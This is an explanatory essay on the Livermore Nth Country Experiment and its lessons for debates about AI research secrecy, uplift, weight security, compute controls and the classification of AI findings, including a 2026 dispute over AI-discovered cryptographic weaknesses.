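# The Nth Country Experiment and its lessons for AI secrecy and uplift studies

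## What was the Nth Country Experiment, and how was it run?

The Nth Country Experiment was a study of how hard it is to design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, ran it from May 1964 to April 1967. The laboratory took three young physicists who knew next to nothing about such weapons, kept classified information away from them, and asked them to design one from the open literature, meaning anything available without a security clearance. They produced a plutonium implosion design on paper. In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Fulton (1967), a State Department official who had heard the laboratory's briefing, told colleagues that the three had "succeeded in achieving a workable nuclear weapons design". The laboratory agreed, though most of the evidence for this is still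 secret and at least one historian is unconvinced.

The experiment interests people who work on artificial intelligence for two reasons. The first is publication secrecy, the practice of withholding research findings or methods so that others cannot use them. If three newcomers could work out a closely guarded design from library books, this kind of secrecy may protect less than its defenders hope. Guarding model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, is a different matter, because anyone who copies the file has the model without having to rediscover anything. The second reason is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other available resources, usually the internet. Measuring uplift requires a baseline, and Livermore recorded how far one capable team could get with public sources and no advice from weapon designers.

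### The Nth country problem and Restricted Data

An Nth country is the next, unnamed state that might acquire nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified records, traces the phrase to intelligence analysts who asked which country would be fourth to get them, after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. After France became the fourth in early 1960, the analysts replaced the number with an N. President Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* of 21 March that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then raised the upper figure to 25.

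Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his forecast combined what states could do with what they would choose to do. Livermore took on a much smaller question. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that the laboratory set aside the politics and the first big technical obstacle, producing the nuclear material, which left only the design of the weapon. The reasons Livermore's managers wanted the answer in 1964, a few months before China's first test, are poorly documented.

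Secrecy law shaped the experiment's arrangements from the start. Restricted Data is the US legal category for nuclear weapons information. The Code of Federal Regulations today defines it by subject, as "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing special nuclear material and using it for energy, unless the government has declassified it. Such information is called "born classified" because it is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if they used only public sources. When the creator is a private person with no government contract, the Code now requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to decide in writing that the information is Restricted Data. The Federation of American Scientists calls even that power "constitutionally questionable" and says that the government last used it in 2001.

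Because the three physicists worked for a weapons laboratory, any deduction they wrote down about how a bomb works was indisputably classified, and they needed a clearance to keep reading their own notes. The laboratory therefore gave them Q clearances, which cover weapon design, and had them work inside its fence, while keeping them away from nearly everything else there.

### The operating rules

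*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reprints a memorandum in which A. J. Hudgins, the designers' single point of contact, gave them six rules. The goal was a credible design, one that could be believed to work, with a "militarily significant yield". Hudgins gave no number for the yield, only the context that a handful of these weapons should be enough to change a small country's standing with other states. When audiences later asked whether anyone had defined the yield more closely, the designers replied that this was all they had ever received.

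The designers could gather unclassified information by any means if they could identify every source afterwards, and they had to record as much of their progress in writing as possible. An informal committee monitored the work. All substantive communication between the committee and the designers also had to be in writing, so that nobody could influence the experiment "in a casual or unrecorded manner". Secretaries would do routine work, but for a computation or a literature search the designers had to submit a specific request stating the problem, its boundary conditions and the result they wanted. The rules also specified that their workbooks, and anything they deduced from unclassified material, legally needed the same protection as the laboratory's other secrets.

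The last rule was to assume that "any material may be fabricated in any shape", so the experiment did not test procurement or manufacturing. Headlines have overlooked this ever since. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes a project that gave postdocs the task of "building The Bomb", but they built nothing. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian of nuclear secrecy Wellerstein (2012) points out that a paper design is a long way from producing the material, making the parts and assembling them without killing yourself.

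### The designers

David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden all received their doctorates in physics in 1964, so they were postdoctoral researchers, not students as many retellings say. The mistake goes back to Frank's own preface, which calls Dobson and Pipkorn "post-graduate students". Dobson had studied beta decay at Berkeley, Pipkorn solid-state physics at Illinois, and Selden liquid helium at Wisconsin. Frank considered them typical of Livermore's recruits in having no training in the physics that weapon designers use. They were not typical of physicists at large, since he later put them in the top quartile of American PhDs.

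Selden was also an Army officer on a three-year tour of duty, posted to Livermore as a research associate. That may be why the Guardian described the experiment in 2003 as a "U.S. Army" project. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) corrected the error. The laboratory belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and civilian scientists managed it.

Before the "test" of their device, Dobson and Selden wrote down what they had known at the start. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. He had attended a one-hour lecture on shock waves and seen an exhibit that imitated a chain reaction with mousetraps and ping-pong balls. His wife had been a chemistry technician at Livermore until 1961, and from her he knew that the chemists analysed bomb debris, though not what they learned from it. He also knew, in outline, the two ways of setting off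 a fission bomb. Selden knew only one of them and did not know about implosion. All he knew about explosives was that TNT was the name of one. He had taken a semester of experimental nuclear physics with a professor who had been at wartime Los Alamos, and the Army had given him three hours of instruction on the effects of nuclear weapons.

His ignorance of nuclear physics was one of his qualifications, but he learned this only after he arrived. For his interview he had recalled all the nuclear physics he could, and he was puzzled that the interviewer did not mind how little he knew.

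### Three man-years

The laboratory planned for the experiment to last one year because Dobson and Pipkorn had one-year appointments. They began in May 1964, nominally half-time, alongside their ordinary research. In December 1964 they chose a plutonium implosion design. They later wrote that they could have submitted a simpler uranium design much sooner, but implosion seemed to have more potential and was a more "appealing problem". Selden joined them full-time in March 1965. By the designers' own accounting, Pipkorn worked half-time until the end of 1965, although the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) states that Selden replaced him.

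Much of the early work was library research. "You just keep going and you find articles and stumble across things," Selden recalled in an interview that the museum quotes. In retrospect, the designers divided their progress into three levels of understanding. The first was a grasp of the basic concepts, which took them no further than a public 1960 report by the National Planning Association. By December 1965 they had reached the second level, having quantified the concepts and produced a first complete design. They reached the third in 1966, when they could meaningfully calculate how the device would behave.

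Nobody planned that last stage. In late 1965 the men thought they would finish after "a month or two" of calculation, and they admitted that they would have submitted the earlier design if they had known how long it would take. They submitted the final design in September 1966, completed their report in December, and were still correcting it the following March.

The "hypothetical test" took place in April 1967. The laboratory's test group told the designers to assume that their device had gone off, and responded to their requests for measurements. On 10 April the committee gave the designers a small party, with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club".

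Frank's summary report treats that date as the formal end, while the 1969 report gives September 1968. Dobson and Selden spent part of the time between those dates briefing the CIA, the State Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the other weapons laboratories. Livermore wanted to keep the pair in their "unclassified" state throughout the tour, so their audiences, who knew things they did not, had to phrase questions without revealing any of it. Laboratory staff did not sit down and talk freely with them until September 1968.

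The work took about three man-years, a good part of it spent on paperwork. In December 1966 the designers estimated that the final report had taken half a man-year. Frank also counted the other documentation and told audiences that writing had taken almost half of the total. The design itself therefore took between one and a half and two and a half man-years. The split between designing and writing is rough, because the men found that writing the report had improved their understanding of the physics.

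### Help without hints

In a real Nth country, the designers would have colleagues to run experiments and large computations. At Livermore, the committee filled that role. The designers wrote out each request, Frank passed it on, and laboratory staff replied in writing. The staff could use the laboratory's computers, but they shared only the results with the designers, not the codes. Experiments had to use techniques available in the open literature, and at least one of the explosives tests, in late 1965, was hypothetical, as was the final one.

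The staff also had orders to volunteer nothing. The people answering the requests knew how bombs worked, so a reply that went beyond the question would have revealed what the designers should have asked. Facial expressions could do the same, and Dobson and colleagues say the rule that communication be in writing was meant to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions." They compare the laboratory's conduct to that of a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether this road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is heading the wrong way.

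The rule hampered the designers. They knew that senior staff would read their requests, and at first they were "reluctant to appear more foolish than necessary", so they put some off and never sent others. Later they spent a great deal of time on wording. Frank conceded that they had lacked the "vital feedback process" of defending their ideas before equally talented colleagues. A real weapons programme would have had an easier time in this respect, but it might not have had Livermore's computers or staff as competent at answering its questions.

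The men could still overhear things in the corridor despite the rules about paper, so they also kept a record of possible leaks, which the summary report includes as an appendix. Dobson listed the buildings he had entered and his errands there, including having a lid welded in the sheet metal shop. All three attended a family lecture on the weapons programme, whose speaker announced that he would try to say nothing useful to any Nth country that might be listening. One physicist kept an interesting paperweight on his desk, and the designers never found out what it was, "because we don't want to ask". When a colleague began to explain what had most surprised him about thermonuclear weapons, Dobson cut him off and left. Selden left his own office after hearing the word "detonation" and the sound of chalk next door, and the neighbour told him afterwards that listening would probably have disqualified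 him.

The designers did learn something from some of these incidents. A department secretary once rushed to collect seminar notices that had gone out before anyone declassified them, and the commotion showed the designers that the subject mattered to the laboratory. Dobson observed that none of the logged conversations would have counted as a leak if the speaker had known nothing about weapon design. The remarks were informative only because the designers knew that the speakers understood it.

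The log is decent but limited evidence that the men worked without classified information. It is their own testimony, and government reviewers have cut many passages, including an entire entry on a possible leak in the literature.

### How the record became public

The experiment's existence and success were never classified, but almost every other detail was Secret Restricted Data (some accounts wrongly say top secret). The Energy Department released part of the summary report in 1995, after the National Security Archive requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. Wellerstein dates the release to 2003, which is when the press found the story. *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003), based on interviews with the designers, appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the Guardian followed with its own story that June.

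In January 2025 the National Security Archive published Fulton's memorandum and the 1969 report on the briefings. Most of the report's roughly 75 pages are blank. Wellerstein told Gizmodo (*The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*) that redaction on this scale felt "rather silly", given what the experiment was meant to show about secrecy. The Archive has appealed, arguing that the department may have withheld information it had already released in the summary report. The designers' bibliography and their full report of December 1966 are still secret. Durso (2019) requested the full report under the same Act, and officials located it but warned that the declassification review would take "quite a long time". The request is still listed as awaiting a response.

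## Did the design work, and what did the experiment show?

Nobody built the device, so the design "worked" only in the sense that people competent to judge it thought it would. The designers thought so too, and wrote in December 1966, in the summary report that Frank edited, that their final design was "credible without a test". They saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon (a hydrogen bomb) without testing one, though they added that they had felt much the same about fission bombs early on. They also predicted, from news reports, that China might test a thermonuclear weapon within about a year, and China did so in 1967. They sound sensible, but their confidence is not much evidence about the design, since they had never seen a real one.

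The best-known evidence is a remark that Dobson recalled for the Guardian in 2003. After the last briefing at Livermore, he said, Frank took the designers aside and told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The designers already had the results of their hypothetical test, so this cannot quite have been the moment when they finally learned how they had done, as Nautilus tells it. Frank's preface mentions that they had received the results, and Dobson and colleagues date this to April 1967, before the briefings began. The designers could also have guessed the outcome from the cake at that month's party. Perhaps the results were only measurements, and Frank later told them what the measurements meant. Government reviewers have blacked out the results, so outsiders cannot check.

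Two papers released in 2025 are better evidence because they were written at the time. One is the notice in which Fulton called the design "workable". He thought the results had fairly serious implications for arms control, but he was repeating what the laboratory had told him. The other is the transcript of the briefing, in which Frank listed the experiment's success among the few facts that were not secret. The questions listed after the transcript include one to the laboratory about whether the "successful outcome" was a surprise.

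### The critique and Wellerstein's objection

F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, two Livermore physicists, wrote a critique of the design for the summary report. The laboratory's detailed calculations, which used simulation programs the designers did not have, differed from two of the designers' numbers. Government reviewers removed the numbers, so readers cannot tell whether the designers' figures were too high or too low. In another fragment, Eby and Germain mention an "extreme sensitivity" in the design and conclude that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". They then give another reason for caution about the yield, but it is also redacted. Their summary begins by saying that the Nth country designers "arrived", and the text immediately after that word is redacted.

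It is unclear how much of this analysis applies to the design that the laboratory "tested". According to a note in the critique, one part of it concerned an early version. The designers also changed their yield prediction in February 1967 and made their last corrections in March.

Wellerstein based his 2012 argument on these fragments. He thought they all showed how much the postdocs did not know, and he found nothing in the summary report to imply that anyone else expected the design to work as they predicted. American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because they had calibrated their equations against thousands of test explosions, and the postdocs could not get that data from a library. His hunch, as he called it, was that the design would have yielded a few kilotons at most. He concluded that "we have no evidence that it was a success", and that it might be misleading to cite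 the experiment as evidence that nuclear weapons are easy to design. Critics had made the same complaint about John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who drew up a bomb design from public sources in the 1970s. Nobody tested his design either, so it showed little more than that a student could produce a plausible drawing.

Wellerstein's conclusion was fair in 2012, but it is too strong now. Frank had edited the critique, so he knew what Eby and Germain had found. More than a year later, he was still telling audiences that the experiment had succeeded. Those audiences included nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos, who could have recognised an unfounded claim. But all of this testimony comes from one laboratory, and much of it from one man, who had coordinated the project.

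The critique also conflicts with the claim of success less than it seems to. Eby and Germain doubted the designers' predicted yield, but no surviving passage denies that the bomb would have exploded. Professionals got yields wrong too. For a 1995 article reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), the sociologist MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Their interviewees considered a prediction pretty good if the actual yield came within 25 per cent of it. Livermore's own first bomb, in 1953, failed so badly that the tower supporting it was still standing afterwards, and its first hydrogen bomb produced less than a tenth of the expected yield. Those designs were ambitious, whereas other countries chose more conservative ones for their first fission tests, all of which seem to have succeeded.

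Livermore's experts probably expected a substantial nuclear explosion but did not trust the designers' figure for its size. Frank summarised the experiment in three conclusions, the third of which drew on the cost estimates. All three remain secret, as do the yields. Selden wrote an epilogue in March 1969, after almost half a year in the laboratory's fission design group, when he could compare his work with real weapons. It might well settle the matter, but declassification reviewers have removed nearly all of it. The National Security Archive writes that the experiment "concluded" that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon, but it is inferring this from the text that remains.

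### What the designers did not have to do

Even if the design was good, the experiment's rules did not require the designers to make anything or obtain plutonium. In an appendix to Frank's report, C. R. Henry estimated what these tasks would cost a country that wanted five to ten weapons a year. Plutonium was the major expense. A reactor and its processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. Assembling the weapons would take a separate complex with a staff of about 400. Henry's plutonium figures are rough, since he took them from published reactor prices and a government study, and he did not estimate how long construction would take. Even so, the three man-years of physicists' time spent on the design were negligible by comparison.

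In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis lists what a nation needs to become a nuclear power. The list, which he calls incomplete, includes fissile material, physicists, chemists, processing plants, electronics specialists, money, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Livermore tested only the physicists and supplied or assumed the rest.

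They were good physicists. When someone asked Frank whether any three physicists could have done it, he said he doubted it, because the laboratory was strict in hiring physicists and stricter still with postdocs, from whom it wanted a "demonstrated ability for independent research". Nautilus therefore goes too far in concluding that "any country" with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a bomb. But Frank placed the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and plenty of countries could find three people as good.

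A more serious limitation is that the laboratory ran the experiment only once, with one team, so nobody knows how often such teams fail. The designers also decided when they were done. If the laboratory had held them to the original one-year schedule, the experiment would have ended in May 1965 without a complete implosion design, and people might now cite it as proof that nuclear weapons are hard to design.

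The designers expected comparisons with wartime Los Alamos but said they could not make a valid one on technical matters. Los Alamos had more people, some of the world's outstanding physicists and a strong motive. The Livermore team had the literature on shock waves, explosives, nuclear physics and reactors published since 1945, and they knew that someone had already built a bomb. Dobson later called this their "big advantage" over Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller. Any real Nth country would have the same two advantages, so they do not weaken the result. Livermore's computers are more of a problem. Fulton mentioned them even in a short notice, as an exception to the rule that the designers worked without special help.

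In other respects the designers had a harder time than a state's scientists would. They had no other colleagues to argue with, and they had to submit a final design without getting feedback from people building it. They also passed over the quicker uranium design. Eby and Germain, who reviewed the work, suspected that they had chosen plutonium because it was the more appealing problem, whereas a government might be "more concerned with quick results". The designers had also argued that making plutonium would bring long-term economic benefits, because the country would learn to build reactors, but Eby and Germain doubted that anyone would consult weapon scientists about the national economy. Three man-years may therefore overstate the design work that a government in a hurry would need.

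### States and terrorists

These findings concern states, which Livermore set out to study. A state can employ the kind of computing and experimental staff that the laboratory lent to its designers. If it also has the fissile material, the experiment is decent evidence that designing a first weapon would not delay it for long.

It is not obvious whether terrorists would find it easier or harder than a country to build a bomb. Wellerstein points out that an explosion too small to matter militarily could still cause enough death and mayhem for a terrorist's purposes. The former Los Alamos designer Theodore Taylor warned in the 1970s that a small group with stolen material could make a crude weapon. But such a group would lack the support of a laboratory like Livermore. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Teller dismissed the idea of a bomb secretly made in a garage as a myth, and that Taylor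 later put his name to a less alarming analysis, which held that the work would require experienced people from several specialities. No one is known to have tried, and MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that they cannot rule it out.

The experiment does little to settle this argument. Its participants aimed for a militarily significant yield and chose a more elaborate design than a terrorist would have reason to attempt. Wellerstein calls the experiment "probably useless" on the question. Selden, who had thought about the question longer than most people, told Stober that a terrorist group could certainly develop a weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. His opinion is informed, but it does not follow from his work at Livermore.

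### Tacit knowledge

MacKenzie and Spinardi's article is mainly about tacit knowledge, the practical skill and judgment that people gain by doing something or by working with experts, and find hard to pass on in writing. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle. They argue that designing and making nuclear weapons depends on such knowledge, and that if everyone stopped for long enough (two generations, say), the skill might die out. Later builders would then have to reinvent the weapons, even if they had the old documents. This raises the question of how the three men in the experiment could produce a design using a library.

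The first of MacKenzie and Spinardi's three kinds of evidence is the history of Los Alamos. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that about six physicists could probably solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, largely because practical matters were less simple than they had looked.

Second, designers told them in interviews that a recruit with a background in relevant physics takes five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook and had given up.

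The third is the record of how nuclear weapons spread. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb, but the Soviets still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain took five years, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

MacKenzie and Spinardi do not name the Livermore experiment in their survey of what was publicly known about bomb design. They come closest when they mention that undergraduates at Princeton and MIT, and scientists awaiting clearance at the weapons laboratories, had drafted "roughly feasible" designs from unclassified documents. The last description does not quite fit Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden, who had their clearances. The omission is understandable, since the government released the first part of the summary report only in 1995, the year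 the article appeared.

The experiment does count against a strong version of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, that nobody could design a working bomb without learning from people who had done it before, though their own claim is more cautious. Three newcomers with no such teachers produced a design that the laboratory counted as a success, in less time than the interviewees' apprenticeships took. Most of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees had worked on sophisticated warheads, which leave little room for error, and they accept that the role of judgment in more basic designs is "more disputable". They also concede that knowing the task is possible helps.

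Much of the difficulty they describe lay in making things, which Livermore assumed could be done. According to the National Security Archive, which draws on later interviews with the designers, the final report apparently had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to fabricate the device, but no machine shop tried. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master it. One American official remarked that having a cookbook does not mean you can make a cake on the first try. The experiment also drew on tacit knowledge, because experienced Livermore staff ran the designers' calculations, though they answered only what the designers asked.

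Frank made a similar point in his briefings. After the war, he said, people widely believed that the atomic bomb had some secret that could pass to another country "on a few pieces of paper". Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, he said, but most technical people would consider the transfer of "knowledge and understanding" much more difficult and at least as important. The Archive thinks he meant tacit knowledge. He may have, but understanding is not always tacit. The designers gained a good deal of understanding from published physics, their own calculations and writing their report, with no expert to teach them. They could not gain well-founded confidence in the yield that way. Eby and Germain found that the designers lacked it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees thought it came only with years of testing.

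## What does it imply for keeping AI research secret?

People who argue about AI secrecy often draw on nuclear history, but no well-known argument about AI appears to rest on the Nth Country Experiment. Zhang and Henderson come close in *AI “Born Secret”?* when they ask whether an AI model could break the law by revealing how to build a bomb, but their example of an amateur designer is Phillips, the Princeton undergraduate. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider whether the US government could classify AI research. They discuss the physicist Leo Szilard, who led an effort to withhold papers on fission early in the Second World War. Nautilus's 2026 account of the experiment does not mention AI.

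The experiment is better evidence than Phillips's drawing because Livermore controlled what the designers could read and had experts assess the result. But it applies to AI only by analogy, and parts of the analogy are poor.

### Rediscovery

The sceptical case is that withholding an idea does not stop capable people from working it out. Livermore's designers worked out a bomb design, helped by knowing that a bomb was possible. An AI company gives its rivals the same help whenever it announces what a new system can do, even without publishing how it works. The rivals can then spend years on the problem knowing that it has a solution.

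AI companies catch up with one another quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models whose weights anyone can download, finds that such models match the capabilities of closed ones within a few months. How their developers catch up is less clear. Withholding papers will not delay them much if they rediscover the methods, but better secrecy might help if they steal the methods or hire people who know them.

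Sceptics can also argue that controls on materials did more than secrecy to limit the spread of the bomb. Robichaud, in the magazine *Asterisk* (2023), writes that knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons spread quickly, and that even determined countries of modest means could build them. Yet only nine countries have them. He considers highly enriched uranium and plutonium the choke points, because countries make them in plants that inspectors can monitor.

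Forecasters expected far more nuclear states than emerged. Robichaud cites a survey by Moeed Yusuf, who found that an overwhelming majority of studies written between 1949 and 1964 treated the spread of the bomb as inevitable. Kennedy's warning in 1963 drew on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. By then only China and Israel had them. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six warheads and dismantled them. The other four never got the bomb. After India's test the CIA listed ten more potential nuclear powers, but only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa have built nuclear weapons since.

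The forecasters were mostly right that these countries could build a bomb, but they wrongly assumed that a country would build one once it could. In Robichaud's view, most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it, influenced by alliances, export controls, sanctions and a growing norm against nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that a secret can get out without disaster following. It is weaker evidence that controls on materials work, because so much of the restraint was political. It is also not very reassuring about AI, which has so many civilian uses that few governments or companies will choose to do without it.

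AI might weaken the controls on nuclear materials too. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) explain that inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because the last stages of making a weapon can take place in small laboratories that are hard to spot. They worry that language models will replace some of the tacit knowledge that design teams need, and will also help countries produce the material covertly. Their model subtracts the world's ability to detect a weapons programme from a country's ability to hide one. Detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20, and AI then erodes detection's lead. They chose these numbers to structure the discussion, not as a forecast, so the model illustrates their worry but adds little evidence for it.

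### The value of delay

Supporters of secrecy can also cite the experiment. Even a well-chosen team with Livermore's help needed three man-years, and a weaker one would probably have taken longer or given up. Even temporary secrecy can be useful if the delay gives other people time to prepare.

Szilard's campaign is the best historical example. Mark and Scher quote an account by Arvin Quist, who wrote a history of classification for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In 1940, American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German physicists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist claims only that the German programme might have gone differently if the American result had been published.

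Secrecy helped in this case because a rival had made a mistake that publication would have corrected. The Livermore designers, by contrast, could check their work against two decades of published physics. If AI is similar, secrecy may help a good deal with a surprising new result but does very little for the tenth paper on a familiar method.

The best-known argument for secrecy in AI is that it gives the leading country time to make the technology safe. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one or two years over China would leave a reasonable margin for making very powerful AI safe, whereas a lead of one or two months would mean a breakneck race. He expected American companies to pull years ahead as they stopped publishing, if their secrets did not leak. By early 2026, the models that anyone could download were only months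 behind. Either the secrets leaked or they were easier to rediscover than Aschenbrenner thought.

The censorship of the experiment's records also suggests that secrecy can protect something valuable even when every fact is public. According to the National Security Archive, government reviewers removed all discussion of the open literature the designers consulted and every bibliography entry for it. Anyone could read those publications, so the sensitive part must be the selection. A newcomer with the list could skip much of the searching that took up the designers' early months. The reviewers may have been overcautious, as they seem to have been elsewhere in the documents. But the government took a similar position in 1979, when it tried to stop a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. Zhang and Henderson recount that it conceded the scientific information was public but objected to the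 article's combination of "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

AI companies probably have secrets of this kind. Researchers have published a huge number of ideas for improving models, most of which are of little use at scale. A company that has tested hundreds of them knows which few are worth using. It could give that knowledge away in a list of references, or lose it when an employee changes jobs. Aschenbrenner thinks many important secrets could be explained in a short conversation. He also thinks companies could protect them, because perhaps only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough.

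### Stolen weights

The experiment has little to do with the theft of weights. Weights are the finished product, whereas Fuchs's description of the American bomb still left the Soviet Union with years of work. Aschenbrenner compares stealing them to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. A thief would need computers to run the model, but not the skill of the people who trained it. Someone who thinks publication secrecy is futile can therefore still want very strict security for weights.

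Model weights go out of date. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would not help China much. The thief would have one model but not know how to make the next, whereas stealing the methods would let them keep building new ones, given enough computers.

Debates about publication often fail to distinguish publishing ideas from releasing model weights. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes an argument about publishing dangerous research that began in February 2019, when OpenAI worried that people would use its GPT-2 model to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. In that case, though, OpenAI held back the weights of the larger versions. Zhang and Henderson also point out that a developer cannot take a model back once it is "in the wild".

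### Computing power and plutonium

If ideas are hard to contain, governments might control the computers instead. Robichaud suggested in 2023 that computing power was probably the limiting factor for AI, as plutonium and enriched uranium are for bombs, and noted that outsiders can locate and observe large clusters of servers.

But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Over three years, roughly the length of the Livermore experiment, that would be a 216-fold improvement. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train at the start would take about 5 × 10²³ at the end. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb did not fall comparably between 1964 and 1967. The result depends heavily on the annual rate, though. Aschenbrenner's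 older estimate of half an order of magnitude a year, about 3.2-fold, gives only a 32-fold improvement over the same period.

Figures from Anthropic also suggest that efficiency matters a great deal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. The company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that outsiders had typically overestimated the computing involved. A government that looked for such projects by searching for enormous training runs could miss some.

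Only developers who know the better algorithms benefit from them, so this progress is a weaker argument against secrecy than it looks. At a sixfold annual rate, a developer whose methods are one year out of date needs six times as much computing to train an equally good model, and one who is three years behind needs 216 times as much. The progress that undermines controls on hardware therefore makes algorithmic secrets more valuable, if companies can keep them for long enough. A four-month lag raises the computing needed by a factor of only about 1.8, which a rival could make up by buying more chips.

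The Livermore designers needed no plutonium to design their bomb, but AI researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Limits on hardware might therefore slow outsiders in rediscovering secret methods as well as in training models.

### Classifying AI research

AI research has no equivalent of Restricted Data. Someone who invents a better training method can normally publish it, and the main obstacle is usually an employer who would rather keep it secret. Mark and Scher examine a proposal to let government agencies classify kinds of AI research, including work done outside government. Researchers who published it anyway would face penalties like those for disclosing other classified information. Mark and Scher call this a sound policy but don't say it should be a priority, and they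 cite the Atomic Energy Act as precedent.

The main legal obstacle is the First Amendment. An order that forbids someone to publish is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from printing the classified Pentagon Papers because the government had not shown that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Officials would therefore have to persuade a judge that a particular piece of AI research met this standard, even if it were classified. Mark and Scher think officials would need hard evidence. With nuclear weapons, the government could point to the destruction the bomb had already caused, but in 2025 it had no similar evidence for AI.

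Howard Morland's hydrogen-bomb article for *The Progressive*, based on interviews and public sources, led to the only case in which a court directly addressed information that is secret from birth. A district court blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published a letter containing similar material. The decision does not bind other courts, and no higher court ruled on the question. The case is also an awkward precedent for secrecy, because Morland had worked out the idea without a clearance and the injunction did not keep it from becoming public.

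Weights may be easier to restrict legally than training algorithms. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect algorithms, which people write and discuss with one another, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They base this on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who in the 1990s challenged the licensing rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. A district court treated his software as speech, but the appeals court declined to extend that to object code, the version that only a computer reads. The Supreme Court has never settled the question. If Mark and Scher are right, the government would have more legal freedom to control weights than ideas, and controlling weights would also achieve more.

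Existing nuclear law might already apply to some AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model may be communicating Restricted Data if it explains how to build a bomb, even if it pieced the explanation together from public sources. If anyone can download the model and retrieve the information, the weights might also count as secret, though this would require the written decision needed for private work. Zhang and Henderson doubt that this is a good long-term approach. They suggest that once ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, it may make more sense to concentrate on later steps than on the information.

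### The dispute over cryptography

In December 2026 the US government and the AI companies were arguing about secrecy in AI research on breaking encryption, where the stakes were immediate. AI models had become good at finding weaknesses in the mathematics that keeps data private, and for a while the companies published those weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to acquire this skill, because the world was choosing its next generation of encryption.

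The later findings concern encryption that people rely on now. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

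On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but not in the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They said there was no immediate threat. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The next day VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had stopped, while Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relayed a Reuters report that all three had.

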